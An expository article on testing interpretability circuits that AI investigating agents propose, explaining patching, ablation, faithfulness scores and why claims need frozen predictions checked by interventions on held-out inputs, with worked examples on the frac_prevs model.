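# Testing circuits proposed by AI agents with causal interventions on unseen inputs

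## Circuits, causal interventions and what an agent claims

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what each part of a trained neural network does and how the parts combine to produce the network's behaviour. Developers design a language model's training, but nobody writes the procedures the model learns from it, so a researcher can read every number inside the model and still not know why it gives one answer rather than another. A common form of explanation is a circuit, a small part of the network that produces a particular behaviour. Until recently, people worked out circuits by hand, which was slow and often took several researchers. Investigating agents, which are language models with tools for running experiments on another model, now do part of this work and write explanations of what they find.

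### The transformer as a graph

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token position a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). An attention head moves information between positions. For each position, it computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, which add up to one, and uses them to take a weighted average of information from those positions. An MLP works on each position separately. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe attention as mostly routing and combining information, and MLPs as often transforming it or retrieving facts.

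The components add their outputs to a running total. Leaving out a rescaling step, the vectors after layer $\ell$ are

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is $h_{\ell-1}$ plus the attention output. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Since every layer only adds to it, the output of a component in the first layer remains a separate term in the sum ten layers later, and any later component can use it directly.

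A transformer can therefore be drawn as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLP layers, and an edge runs from each component to every later component that receives its output. GPT-2 Small, a heavily studied 2019 model with 117 million parameters, has about 32,000 such edges at one common level of detail. A circuit is a subgraph whose nodes and edges together produce a given behaviour.

The researcher chooses how finely to divide the graph. Nodes can be single neurons or directions in the activations that correspond to a concept, and some analyses give every token position its own node. The researcher must also define the scope of the behaviour. Barez and colleagues distinguish circuits for a capability, which a researcher defines by a dataset of prompts, from circuits that trace how the model answered one prompt. The investigating agents discussed below explain circuits for a capability,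 so their explanations have to hold over many prompts.

### Patching, ablation and steering

Observing activations (the numbers that components output during a run) shows only which of them correlate with which outputs. To find out which activations affect the answer, researchers intervene by changing an activation partway through a run and checking what happens to the answer.

In activation patching, the experimenter replaces a component's activation with the same component's activation on another input, the donor prompt. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) gives the example of running a model on "the capital of France is" while patching in activations from "the capital of Italy is". If patching one component turns "Paris" into "Rome", that component carries information about which country the prompt names. Patching can show which components carry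 information that differs between the two prompts, but not which carry information the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. A narrower version, path patching, changes the signal along a single edge, so only one receiving component gets the donor's value.

Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its activation with something the experimenter chooses. Zero ablation uses zeros. Mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a set of prompts, which keeps whatever is constant across them and erases what varies. Resampling ablation uses the component's activation from a donor prompt, so it is the same operation as patching, but done to remove the contribution. Some researchers call all three methods activation patching. An ablation can show whether a behaviour depends on a component, at least with the chosen replacement.

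The choice of replacement can change the results of a circuit search. Some researchers object to zeros and averages because both can put the model in a state that no real input would produce. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, preferred donor activations because more interpretability projects had used them. But on two tiny transformers whose algorithms they already knew, their search method did poorly with donor activations and recovered the circuits perfectly with zeros.

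Steering adds a direction to the activations, or scales one already there, to push the output in a predicted way, for instance towards refusing a request. Success shows that the direction is enough to change the behaviour, but not that the model normally produces the behaviour through that direction alone. Barez and colleagues point out that a model may represent refusal in several layers and components, and that a direction that steers refusal may capture only part of that representation.

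### Faithfulness

An experimenter can ablate a circuit and see whether the behaviour fails, or ablate everything except the circuit and see whether the behaviour survives. Faithfulness puts a number on survival. To run the circuit alone, the experimenter fixes the signals on all outside edges to replacement values and lets the edges inside respond to the prompt as usual. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, define the score as

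$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $N$ is the full network, $C$ is the circuit with everything else ablated, and $\varnothing$ is the network with every component ablated. The function $m$ measures the behaviour, usually as a difference in logits, which are the raw scores a model gives to candidate next tokens. The value $f$ is the share of the model's behaviour, above the fully ablated baseline, that the circuit recovers by itself.

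Suppose the prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", and $m$ is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". If $m$ is 4 for the full model, −1 for the fully ablated model and 3 for the circuit, then $f = (3+1)/(4+1) = 0.8$. A circuit that produces the behaviour more strongly than the full model scores above 1. Some researchers instead measure how far the circuit's whole distribution over next tokens diverges from the model's, where zero means a perfect match.

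Faithfulness scores have no natural pass mark. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) follows earlier work in calling a circuit faithful when it recovers at least 85% of the difference. The complete network scores exactly 1, so a high score is informative only if the circuit is small. The score measures how much behaviour the circuit can support rather than how much the intact model relies on it, and these can differ because other components may take over when the circuit is removed. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) therefore pairs faithfulness with a measure of the damage done by patching the circuit, and the two measures often disagree. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in a behaviour, and that circuits that are small, necessary and sufficient are rare.

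The formula does not include any claim about what the components do, so two researchers could agree on every node and edge, give incompatible accounts of how the circuit works, and report the same $f$.

### Finding a circuit and explaining it

Localization means finding the subgraph, which several algorithms now do with little human help. Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which works backwards from the output and cuts one edge at a time. It leaves an edge out if the cut moves the output distribution further from the full model's by less than a set threshold. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) presents EAP (edge attribution patching), which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each edge, so that no edge needs a separate run. EAP-IG (EAP with integrated gradients) adds up such estimates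 along a path between the clean and corrupted inputs, because an estimate from a single gradient can be inaccurate when the network responds non-linearly.

Explanation means stating what the located parts compute. Given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", GPT-2 Small completes the year with a number above 17. ACDC picked out 68 edges for this behaviour, all of which human researchers had already found, but a list of edges doesn't explain how the model compares two numbers. Researchers explained the comparison by showing that some early components respond to the "17" and later ones raise the scores of years greater than 17. Conmy and colleagues left this step to researchers. Sharkey and colleagues confirm that later tools of the same type did too, and they describe the step as repeated rounds of guesses and custom experiments, of which published papers usually show only the last.

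Language-model agents now carry out this loop. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 that was given a task, 20 prompts and the list of components in an already published circuit. For each component, the agent examined results, wrote three to five hypotheses and chose the next experiments, repeating these steps until it settled on a description. This took 4.5 rounds and 14 tool calls on average. The agent could view attention patterns, patch activations on prompts it wrote itself, and decode intermediate vectors into the tokens they make more likely. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) presents a stricter routine called HyVE. Its agent first observes a component without intervening, then proposes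 a role and must test it with an intervention. If the test fails, the agent returns to the proposal step, for at most three rounds. In both projects, a person supplied the circuit.

### What a circuit claim contains

The output of all this is a circuit claim: a statement of which components form a circuit, what each one does, and for which inputs this holds. Khan and colleagues' running example is about as small as such a claim can get. The model, frac_prevs, is a two-layer transformer that reads a sequence of letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x":

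$$y_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} z_i, \qquad z_i = 1 \text{ if letter } i \text{ is "x", otherwise } 0.$$

For (c, x, a) the marks $z_i$ are 0, 1, 0, and the output is (0, 1/2, 1/3).

People know how this model works because they designed it. It comes from InterpBench, a set of small transformers built from short programs. A compiler turns each program into a transformer, and a second step trains a new network to have more natural-looking weights while keeping the program's steps in known places. In frac_prevs, the first layer's MLP marks each "x", and one attention head in the second layer averages the marks over all positions up to the current one. A head's attention weights always add up to one, so if it spreads them evenly over $t$ positions, each gets $1/t$, and the weighted sum of the marks is the running fraction.

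The circuit claim for frac_prevs has four parts, and each of them could be wrong while the others are right.

**Membership** is the list of components in the circuit, such as one particular MLP and one particular head, with nothing else included. Faithfulness bears most directly on this part of a claim. The list can be wrong because it omits a component that contributes or includes one that doesn't.

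**Roles** are what each component does. HyVE instructs the agent to specify in its hypothesis what the component computes, on which positions or tokens, and what it contributes downstream. For the MLP in frac_prevs, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 saw that the outputs for "x" and for other letters were about 2.65 apart, while the outputs for the other letters were within 0.07 of one another. It proposed that the MLP detects "x". This is a good guess from a correlation, but the measurement shows only that the MLP responds differently to "x", not whether anything later in the model uses the difference.

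**Connections** specify where each component's output goes. In frac_prevs, the head averages the marks that the MLP made. A different model could have the same two components, but with the head picking out each "x" directly from the token vectors and the MLP's output serving some other purpose. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a list of retained components cannot distinguish between circuits with the same parts and different wiring, and it specifies circuits by edges for most of its tasks.

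**Scope** is the range of inputs for which all this holds. Suppose an agent had seen frac_prevs run only on sequences of three letters. The claims "the head averages over everything so far" and "the head averages over the last three positions" would fit all its data equally well. But they imply different outputs at the fourth position of (x, c, a, b), where the true answer is 1/4 and a three-letter window would give 0.

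Published human work has also described components too broadly. In Pythia-160M, another small language model, researchers had labelled one head in the circuit for the Mary-and-John task a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. When their agent could not reliably reproduce this pattern, Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 stretches of ordinary text. The previous token got the most attention in only 42% of cases. The head may well behave as described on some inputs, but as a general description the label would be wrong more often than not.

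Frac_prevs is much easier than most of what agents will face. The 84 circuits in Khan and colleagues' benchmark have about two components each, whereas the published circuits that Haklay and colleagues used have between 8 and 64 attention heads, in models where nobody wrote the program and there is no known correct circuit to compare against. Sharkey and colleagues complain that the field has often treated hypotheses about components as conclusions, and agents can now write such hypotheses faster than people can check them. Anyone who wants to use a component to monitor or edit a model needs the claim about that component to be true. Which tests must such a claim pass before others rely on it?

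## The case for requiring a held-out test, and how one works

Khan and colleagues end their study of HyVE with the rule that nobody should accept a plausible explanation of a circuit until an intervention has confirmed it, and that failed and unfinished experiments should stay visible to the people reviewing the work. They apply the rule even to first guesses that turn out to be right.

The rule leaves open which inputs the intervention should use. In HyVE, the agent picks them and may revise its claim after seeing the result. A stricter, held-out test runs the interventions on inputs the agent has never seen, and someone writes down what the claim predicts before anyone runs the model. One reason to require this is that interpretability explanations that looked good have done badly under intervention. Another is that, as statisticians have long known, the data that suggested a hypothesis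 are a poor test of it.

A held-out test also fits what many researchers want from interpretability. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach some other practical goal. Researchers can show the first kind of understanding by predicting what a patch will do on a new prompt. If they can only account for prompts they have already studied, they may still have that understanding, but they haven't shown it.

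### Explanations that scored well and had little causal effect

In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 write a short description of what each of some 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL responds to. GPT-4 then simulated each neuron's activations from its description, and they scored the description by how well the simulated activations correlated with the real ones. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8 and checked those descriptions on new inputs.

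They first tested the descriptions without intervening. For each description, they gathered sentences containing strings it covered and other sentences on which the neuron was active. The neurons responded to only 64% of the strings their descriptions covered, and the descriptions covered only half of the strings the neurons responded to. For example, a neuron that GPT-4 had described as responding to days of the week was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but inactive on "Thursday" in another.

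A description like that can score 0.8 because the score used ten excerpts per neuron, five on which the neuron was most active and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000", with the description "2000 and 2001". The mistake shows up only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand does, the chance of catching the mistake is $1 - 0.999^5$, or about 0.5%, so the wrong description will nearly always get a perfect score.

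Huang and colleagues then used interchange interventions, their term for activation patching with a prediction about what the new output should be. If a group of neurons carries the year, patching in its activations from "The year after 2000 is" during a run on "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. They measured how often the answer changed as predicted for tasks such as converting units, changing verb tenses and recalling capitals. They compared the neurons that GPT-4's explanations ranked highest for a concept with random neurons and with neurons whose activity correlated with the relevant tokens.

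On most tasks, the neurons GPT-4 picked did about as well as random ones. The neurons it picked for numbers did better than random, but still far worse than those picked by correlation.

The correlation method found groups of neurons with strong effects among the same neurons that the explanations covered, so the choice of neurons as the unit doesn't fully account for the explanations' poor results. It may still have contributed, since Huang and colleagues found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the answer, and they suspect that models spread concepts over many neurons. The 2023 version of GPT-4 is a weak stand-in for current agents, so these error rates shouldn't be applied to them. The gap between the original scores and the later test results is more worrying. Within the sample of 300, a description's original score had almost no correlation (−0.1) with how well it predicted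 activations on the new sentences, though all 300 had high original scores, which would weaken any correlation.

### Deriving the interventions from the claim

*Causal Scrubbing* (Chan et al., Redwood Research, 2022) extends this kind of test from neurons to whole circuits. The researcher writes the claim as a small diagram of steps that a person can follow, and matches each step to a part of the model. The claim implies that many activations are interchangeable, so the interventions can be derived from it mechanically.

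In their example, a model receives three numbers. The claim is that component A checks whether the first number is above 3, component B checks whether the second is, and component D combines the two checks, while component C and the third number don't matter. A's check gives the same result on the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so if the claim is right, an experimenter can move A's activation from one run to the other without changing how well the model does. Anything that supposedly doesn't matter, such as C's activation, can come from any input.

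Causal scrubbing works backwards from the output, making every replacement the claim permits in a single run, and then compares the scrubbed model's performance with the original's. Replacement activations come from other inputs rather than being set to zero or an average. Redwood Research chose this because the claim is that a component's activation carries no relevant information about the input, not that the model could do without the component.

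A vague claim permits few replacements, so the test is unlikely to refute it. The team tested this on a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses balances. Claims about three attention heads recovered 88% or 84% of the model's performance, depending on which heads the team described in detail. When the team included both sets of details, the figure fell to 72%.

Their other case was induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts "B" when it sees "A" again. In the simple account, a first-layer head records which token came before each position, and a second-layer head uses that record to find the earlier "A" and copy what followed it. In a two-layer model, this account recovered only 35% of performance. The team then let the second-layer head match three consecutive tokens instead of one, allowed information to travel along more paths, and treated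 three first-layer heads as special cases. The revised account recovered 86%.

Redwood Research recommends using the method this way, "in the inner loop" of research, and it clearly helped to find a better account. But the team was watching the score while it made the changes that led to the 86%, and the post reports no final run on held-out text. When a handful of people make a few changes, the inflation in the score may well be small. It matters more when an agent can try hundreds of changes.

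One member of the team later wrote in a comment that they no longer knew how to interpret a score like 50%, which could mean that an explanation is mostly right or that it is useless for any serious purpose. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, still thought the measure was much more reasonable than its competitors. He also wrote that the poor scores had persuaded the team to stop working on interpretability.

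### Discovery data can't test the claim they produced

The same patch on the same component is a discovery intervention if anyone may still change the claim after seeing the result, and a held-out intervention if no one may.

Khan and colleagues ran HyVE, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a circuit that adds three numbers A, B and C in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary trained language model. HyVE first proposed that one attention head was the main route by which C reached the final position. Ablating the head did not change the model's accuracy. HyVE then proposed that the head was a backup, needed only when two other heads were missing. It ablated all three, and accuracy dropped significantly further. The revised claim matches the researchers' reference description.

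Interventions during discovery are worth running. On the benchmark of small transformers, removing HyVE's validation loop cut the share of correct task descriptions from 83% to 69% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 75% to 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, although the other two models lost only 3 points and 1 point. But if two ideas fail during discovery, the agent can try a third, shaped to fit both failures. The final claim therefore fits the discovery data partly because the agent discarded claims that didn't. On a held-out test, the agent can't adjust anything, so the result either confirms the claim or refutes it.

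It is easy to work out how much this can matter. Suppose a false claim has a 5% chance of passing a given test by luck, and an agent tries $N$ false claims, each with its own independent chance. The probability that at least one passes is

$$P = 1 - 0.95^N.$$

For $N = 20$ this is 64%. If the agent reports only the claim that passed, the result looks exactly like a true claim that passed on its first attempt. Twenty attempts are also cheap. Khan and colleagues put the cost of explaining one of their small circuits at $0.40 to $1.76, depending on which commercial model runs the agent, so twenty separate explanations of one circuit would cost about $8 to $35.

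Now suppose the agent has to submit one claim for a single test on fresh data. If all twenty claims are false, there is still a 64% chance that at least one passed on the old inputs by chance. Passing by chance on those inputs doesn't make a false claim more likely to pass on new ones, so the submitted claim again has a 5% chance of passing. The chance that a false claim passes both tests is therefore $0.64 \times 0.05$, or about 3%.

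These numbers are illustrative. The 5% is an assumption, and a false claim that makes nearly the same predictions as the truth would pass much more often. An agent's guesses also aren't independent. They tend to resemble one another, so they will often pass or fail together, which makes 64% too high. But an agent that can see why a guess failed can write the next one to avoid that failure, which makes 64% too low.

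For a fixed list of hypotheses, statisticians have a simpler remedy. They make each test harder to pass. If each of twenty false claims has a 0.25% chance of passing, the chance that any passes is at most 5%. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) points out that such corrections don't apply when the analyst chooses each hypothesis after seeing earlier results, as an investigating agent does. Readers of a finished explanation also usually can't count the attempts, which they would need to do to apply the correction.

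### What happens when someone reuses the held-out set

The same arithmetic applies to the held-out set itself, which becomes discovery data after an agent's first attempt. If an agent can revise a failed claim and retest it on the same inputs, for up to three attempts in all, a false claim's chance of passing rises from 5% to $1 - 0.95^3$, or 14%.

Dwork and colleagues show how far this can go with an experiment on pure noise. They generated 10,000 random variables and labeled each data point at random, so no method could predict the labels with better than 50% accuracy. They put 10,000 points in a training set and another 10,000 in a held-out set. The simulated analyst looked for variables that correlated with the label in the training set and kept those whose correlation had the same sign in the held-out set. A classifier built from 500 of these variables had a reported accuracy of over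 63% on both sets, but 50% on new data. Each variable's correlation with the label was a coincidence, typically of about 1%. The classifier appeared to work because the analyst had used the held-out set to select 500 coincidences that were present in both sets.

Their theory gives a worst case for how quickly a held-out set wears out. Suppose that any claim chosen in advance has a probability $\beta$ of passing by luck. If the person or agent choosing the claim has already learned $k$ yes-or-no answers about the held-out set, there are $2^k$ possible combinations of answers, and each could have led to a different claim. The guarantee weakens to

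$$P(\text{wrong pass}) \le 2^k \beta.$$

With $\beta = 5\%$ and three answers, the bound is 40%. With five answers it exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. Most real searches won't exploit the answers well enough to reach the bound (the three attempts above gave 14%), but it is a good reason to tell the agent very little. Listing which of 200 prompts failed may reveal 200 bits, compared with one bit for a single verdict.

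Dwork and colleagues also propose two algorithms for reusing a held-out set safely. With Thresholdout, the analyst never sees the held-out data directly. If a result on the training data is close to the held-out result, the analyst learns only that the two agree. Otherwise, the analyst receives the held-out result with random noise added. In the experiment on noise, Thresholdout prevented the false 63%. The other algorithm, SparseValidate, answers yes-or-no questions about the held-out set until the analyst reaches a fixed limit on either questions or failures.

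For many circuits, it is easier to make a new held-out set each time. A program can easily generate sequences of letters or thousands of prompts about Mary and John. The algorithms would be more useful for a behaviour that researchers have seen on only a few hundred prompts, where every held-out prompt leaves one fewer for discovery.

### A held-out test of frac_prevs

The running-fraction model from the previous section is a good place to try the procedure, because people know the right answer. *Tracr* (2023), which introduced the compiler behind the model, compares ordinary interpretability research to inventing a microscope lens without being able to point it at a familiar shape. If the test fails to confirm the true claim about frac_prevs, or fails to rule out false ones, it won't be much use on a model that nobody designed.

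frac_prevs is also an easy case, because *InterpBench* (2024) trained it using interventions. The training rewarded the network for responding to swapped activations as the compiled program would, and penalized contributions from components outside the circuit. Ordinary language models get no such training, so the true claim should do better here than a true claim about one of them would.

The first step is to fix the wording of the claim before testing it. Here the claim is that the MLP marks each "x", that the head averages all the marks so far evenly, that no other component matters, and that this holds for every sequence the model accepts. The agent is held to every part of the claim. When HyVE used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to explain this head, it correctly described the head as computing the running fraction, but added that the head attends preferentially to positions with an "x", when it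 actually attends evenly. Human-readable explanations often contain a mistake of this size, and no test will catch it if the agent can drop the sentence after seeing the results.

Next, someone turns the claim into numerical predictions. A prediction that performance will fall isn't enough. The agent planned to check its account of the head by mean-ablating it and seeing how the effect varied with the running fraction. Khan and colleagues rated this plan as only partly sound, because the output could change in the expected way whether the head attends evenly, attends mostly to each "x" or uses some similar strategy. The frozen claim supports something more exact. If an experimenter replaces the mark at position $j$, changing its value from $z_j$ to $z_j'$, the output at position $t$ should change by

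$$\Delta y_t = \frac{z_j' - z_j}{t} \quad \text{if } t \ge j, \qquad \Delta y_t = 0 \quad \text{if } t < j.$$

Suppose the original prompt is (c, x, a), whose outputs are 0, 1/2 and 1/3, and the donor prompt is (b, c, x). The experimenter copies the MLP's activation at position 3, where the donor has an "x", into the run on the original prompt. This changes the marks from 0, 1, 0 to 0, 1, 1, so the last output should rise from 1/3 to 2/3 and the first two should not change.

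The predictions are more informative when compared with those of rival explanations. One rival explanation is that the MLP contributes nothing and the head picks out each "x" directly from the token vectors. Another is that the head averages only the last three marks. The table shows what each explanation predicts for the last output.

| Input | Intervention | Frozen claim | MLP is idle | Last three marks only |
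|---|---|---|---|---|
| (c, x, a) | none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| (c, x, a) | put an "x" mark at position 3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| (c, x, a) | remove the "x" mark at position 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| (x, c, a, b) | none | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| (x, c, a, b) | put an "x" mark at position 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

The idle-MLP rival gives the right output for every sequence as long as nobody intervenes, so a tester could run the model on a million new inputs without finding a reason to reject it. A single patch is enough to show that it is wrong. On sequences of three letters or fewer, the three-mark rival predicts the same result as the frozen claim for every patch to the marks, so no number of these patches can distinguish the two. It fails on longer sequences, even without a patch. Redwood Research reports the same limit for causal scrubbing, which can't distinguish two features that always occur together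 in its dataset. The best argument for requiring both interventions and unseen inputs is that each catches an error the other misses.

The agent's mistake about the head calls for a different intervention. The experimenter can overwrite the head's attention weights so that every letter up to the current one gets the same weight. If the head already attends evenly, the output shouldn't change. If it favours each "x", the output should move. (Looking at the attention weights would also reveal this particular mistake.)

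Once the predictions are on file, the tester draws the inputs, the positions to patch and the donors, and keeps them where the agent can't read them. The donors need to be secret too, since a claim can fit the peculiarities of a few familiar donors as easily as those of a few familiar prompts. Choosing which kinds of input and intervention to include is harder, but they should at least cover the claim's stated scope. For frac_prevs that means sequences of every length the model accepts. The tester may discard draws for which the claim and a rival give the same prediction, but only before anyone runs the model.

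The tester also needs controls. One is to replace the mark of an "a" with the mark of a "b". Both should be 0, so the output should stay the same. If it jumps, the patching itself is disturbing the model. Another control is to patch a different head in the second layer, which should have no effect if the claim is right.

Then the tester runs everything and compares the results with the predictions, using a tolerance fixed in advance. In HyVE's own experiments, the agent replaced the MLP's output for an "x" with its output for another letter and measured a normalized effect of about 0.97, where 1 would be the full predicted shift. The reverse patch gave 0.99. In the example above, 99% of the shift would put the last output at about 0.66 instead of 0.67. HyVE's measurements are discovery data, so they can help set the tolerance but can't count towards the verdict.

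An invented tally shows how the decision might go. Suppose the model accepts up to eight letters. The tester draws 200 sequences, 80 with two or three letters and 120 longer, and patches one mark in each. A prediction counts as correct if the last output is within 0.05 of it. Before running the model, the tester has dropped any draw on which the predictions of the claim and the idle-MLP rival differ by 0.1 or less, and any longer sequence on which those of the claim and the three-mark rival differ by 0.1 or less.

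| Invented results | Short sequences (80) | Longer sequences (120) | All (200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen claim correct | 76 | 112 | 188 |
| Idle-MLP rival correct | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Three-mark rival correct | 76 | 4 | 80 |

The claim is right in 94% of cases. The 95% confidence interval for the rate over all such interventions is about 90% to 97% (by Wilson's method, which works well for rates near 100%). The claim passes if the pass mark, also fixed in advance, required the whole interval to be above 85%. On the short sequences alone, the claim would have tied with the three-mark rival.

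Sample size matters a lot. If the tester had run only 20 interventions and 19 had matched the prediction, the rate would be slightly higher, at 95%, but the interval would run from about 76% to 99% and the claim would fail. The interval also assumes independent draws. Ten patches to each of 20 sequences would make 200 interventions, but they would provide less information than one patch to each of 200 sequences.

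The tester judges each version of a claim only once. If a version fails, the agent can study the failures and submit a new one, which is tested on new inputs. The failed attempt stays on the record so that readers can see how many tests the claim took to pass. Khan and colleagues ask for the same treatment of unsuccessful experiments generally.

### Researchers accepted human-made circuits on less

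An obvious objection is that requiring a held-out test unfairly holds agents' claims to a harder standard than people's. Researchers published circuits for years without sealed inputs or frozen predictions, other people built on the results, and the field learned a lot.

The old standard wasn't especially good at catching mistakes. Redwood Research wrote in 2022 that researchers had generally relied on ad hoc methods to judge their interpretations, and one of its examples was the research on induction heads, which offered six lines of evidence. In a later test, the simple account of induction recovered 35% of performance. The test used one small model and a deliberately naive version of the account, so it doesn't refute the earlier work, but Shlegeris concluded from it that induction heads are less simple than many people had claimed. The "previous-token head" in Pythia-160M is another case,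 since its label often failed on ordinary text. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* has since applied formal statistical tests to six published circuits, but its results are more relevant to how strict a pass mark should be.

The selection argument also applies to claims made by people. A person who tries twenty ideas and publishes the one that worked faces the same 64% chance that at least one would pass by luck. Working slowly gives people some protection. A team that spends months on one circuit has time to notice problems, and its members usually understand the experiments well enough to distrust a lucky result. That protection disappears when an agent can produce a finished explanation for a dollar or two.

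For consistency, circuits proposed by human researchers and by AI agents should both face a held-out test, starting with agents because they produce more claims. The test is also easier to enforce with agents. A tester can log every experiment an agent runs, count its attempts, and keep the held-out inputs on a machine the agent can't access. Few researchers could give an equally complete record of what they tried and looked at before settling on a circuit.

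## The case that a wrong circuit can still pass

Unseen inputs are good at exposing a mistake like the three-mark claim about frac_prevs, because the false claim and the true one predict different outputs on longer sequences. Some researchers think interventions have a more basic weakness, because a claim can correctly predict the result of every patch in a test and still misdescribe how the model produces the behaviour. This can happen when the patch itself changes how the model works, or when several mechanisms would give the same results. In these cases, a larger held-out set may only make the tester more confident in the wrong claim.

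### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Geng and colleagues asked whether a faithfulness score identifies the better of two given circuits. They were concerned that the replacements used to run a circuit alone give its components inputs they wouldn't get in the intact model, a problem they call context distortion. The published circuit for the Mary-and-John task has 963 edges, about 3% of the edges in GPT-2 Small, so the experimenter replaces nearly everything around it. Even if each replacement is a real activation from a donor prompt, the mixture of signals from two prompts may never occur in normal use. A circuit could score well because it happens to work in that mixture, whether or not the model relies on it.

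The experiment covered 14 tasks. Four use pretrained language models with previously published circuits: the Mary-and-John task, completing a year, completing Python documentation, and forming acronyms. The other ten use InterpBench models, whose circuits are known. The discovery methods used their own prompts, the faithfulness score came from a separate set of 100 validation prompts, and the score that decided which circuit was better came from another 100 test prompts.

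The faithfulness score is

$$F_a(S) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in V}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_M(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{S,a}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big].$$

Here $V$ is the validation set, $p_M$ is the full model's distribution over answers, and $p_{S,a}$ is the distribution when everything outside circuit $S$ is replaced with values of type $a$ (donor activations, averages or zeros). $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two distributions are, so a circuit that matches the full model exactly scores 0 and any other scores below 0.

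The held-out score is

$$Q(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in T}\Big[\frac{1}{|I_x|}\sum_{i \in I_x} \mathbf{1}\{\hat y_S(x,i) = \hat y_M(x,i)\}\Big],$$

where $T$ is the test set and $I_x$ contains the positions at which prompt $x$ calls for an answer. In words, $Q$ is the share of answers on which the circuit agrees with the full model, including the model's mistakes. (For the year task, any year later than the starting one counts as correct.) $Q$ always uses donor activations, with three donors for each prompt, whatever kind of replacement $F$ uses.

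Geng and colleagues say that $F$ misranks a pair when it ranks the circuit with the lower $Q$ above the other. Both circuits in a pair have the same size, so neither has the advantage of keeping more of the model.

They ran each of four discovery methods (EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP) 30 times on every task. Edge-SP uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep. They then compared circuits that the same method had found for the same task. The table gives the results when $F$ also used donor activations. The loss is the average gap in $Q$, in percentage points, across the misranked pairs.

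| Method | Misranked, pretrained models | Mean loss | Misranked, InterpBench | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 | 7.2% | 0.3 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 | 2.5% | 0.1 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 | 8.4% | 0.3 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 | 16.2% | 0.1 |

On the pretrained models, $F$ ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, but that circuit was usually only slightly worse. The median loss was 0.67 points, which is two answers out of 300 on a task with 100 test prompts, three donors each, and one answer per prompt. Only 36 of the 959 misrankings involved a loss of five points or more. Many of the rest could be sampling noise that another set of test prompts would reverse. $F$ and $Q$ can also disagree because $F$ depends on the whole distribution and $Q$ only on the top answer, so a tiny shift between two nearly tied answers can change $Q$ while hardly affecting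 $F$.

Changing the formula for $F$ didn't remove the problem. Geng and colleagues also tried two scores based on the gap between right and wrong answers, one using logits and one using probabilities. Across all three kinds of replacement, the worse circuit did better on all three scores in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons on the pretrained models.

The losses were much larger in a second experiment, which involved no discovery method. Geng and colleagues edited the known circuits by replacing anywhere from one component to 75% of the circuit with components from outside it. $F$ misranked 3.7% of pairs of these edited circuits with donor activations, for an average loss of 2.9 points, and 33% with zero ablation, for an average loss of 28.8 points. On one InterpBench task, zero ablation ranked the edited circuit above the known correct one in 72% of comparisons, compared with about 1% for donor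 activations. The circuits that zero ablation wrongly ranked higher were on average 61 points worse. An agent that chose its circuits by zero ablation alone could easily submit a bad one.

These results don't count against held-out tests in general, because $Q$ itself comes from interventions on unseen prompts, and only $Q$ revealed that $F$ had favored the wrong circuit. But $Q$ only shows which of two circuits better reproduces the model's answers. As Geng and colleagues acknowledge, a circuit can match those answers without being the mechanism. If $F$ and $Q$ both favored a wrong circuit, this experiment would count the choice as correct.

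### Restoring the signals around a circuit

To test whether context distortion caused the misrankings, Geng and colleagues selected 100 pairs that $F$ had misranked on both the validation and the test prompts. They left the circuits unchanged and restored some of the outside signals to the values they have in the intact model on the same prompt. For each pair, they tried restoring up to 50 sets of connections, ten at each of five sizes. In 96 of the 100 pairs, restoring at least one of these sets made $F$ rank the better circuit higher on both the validation and the test prompts.

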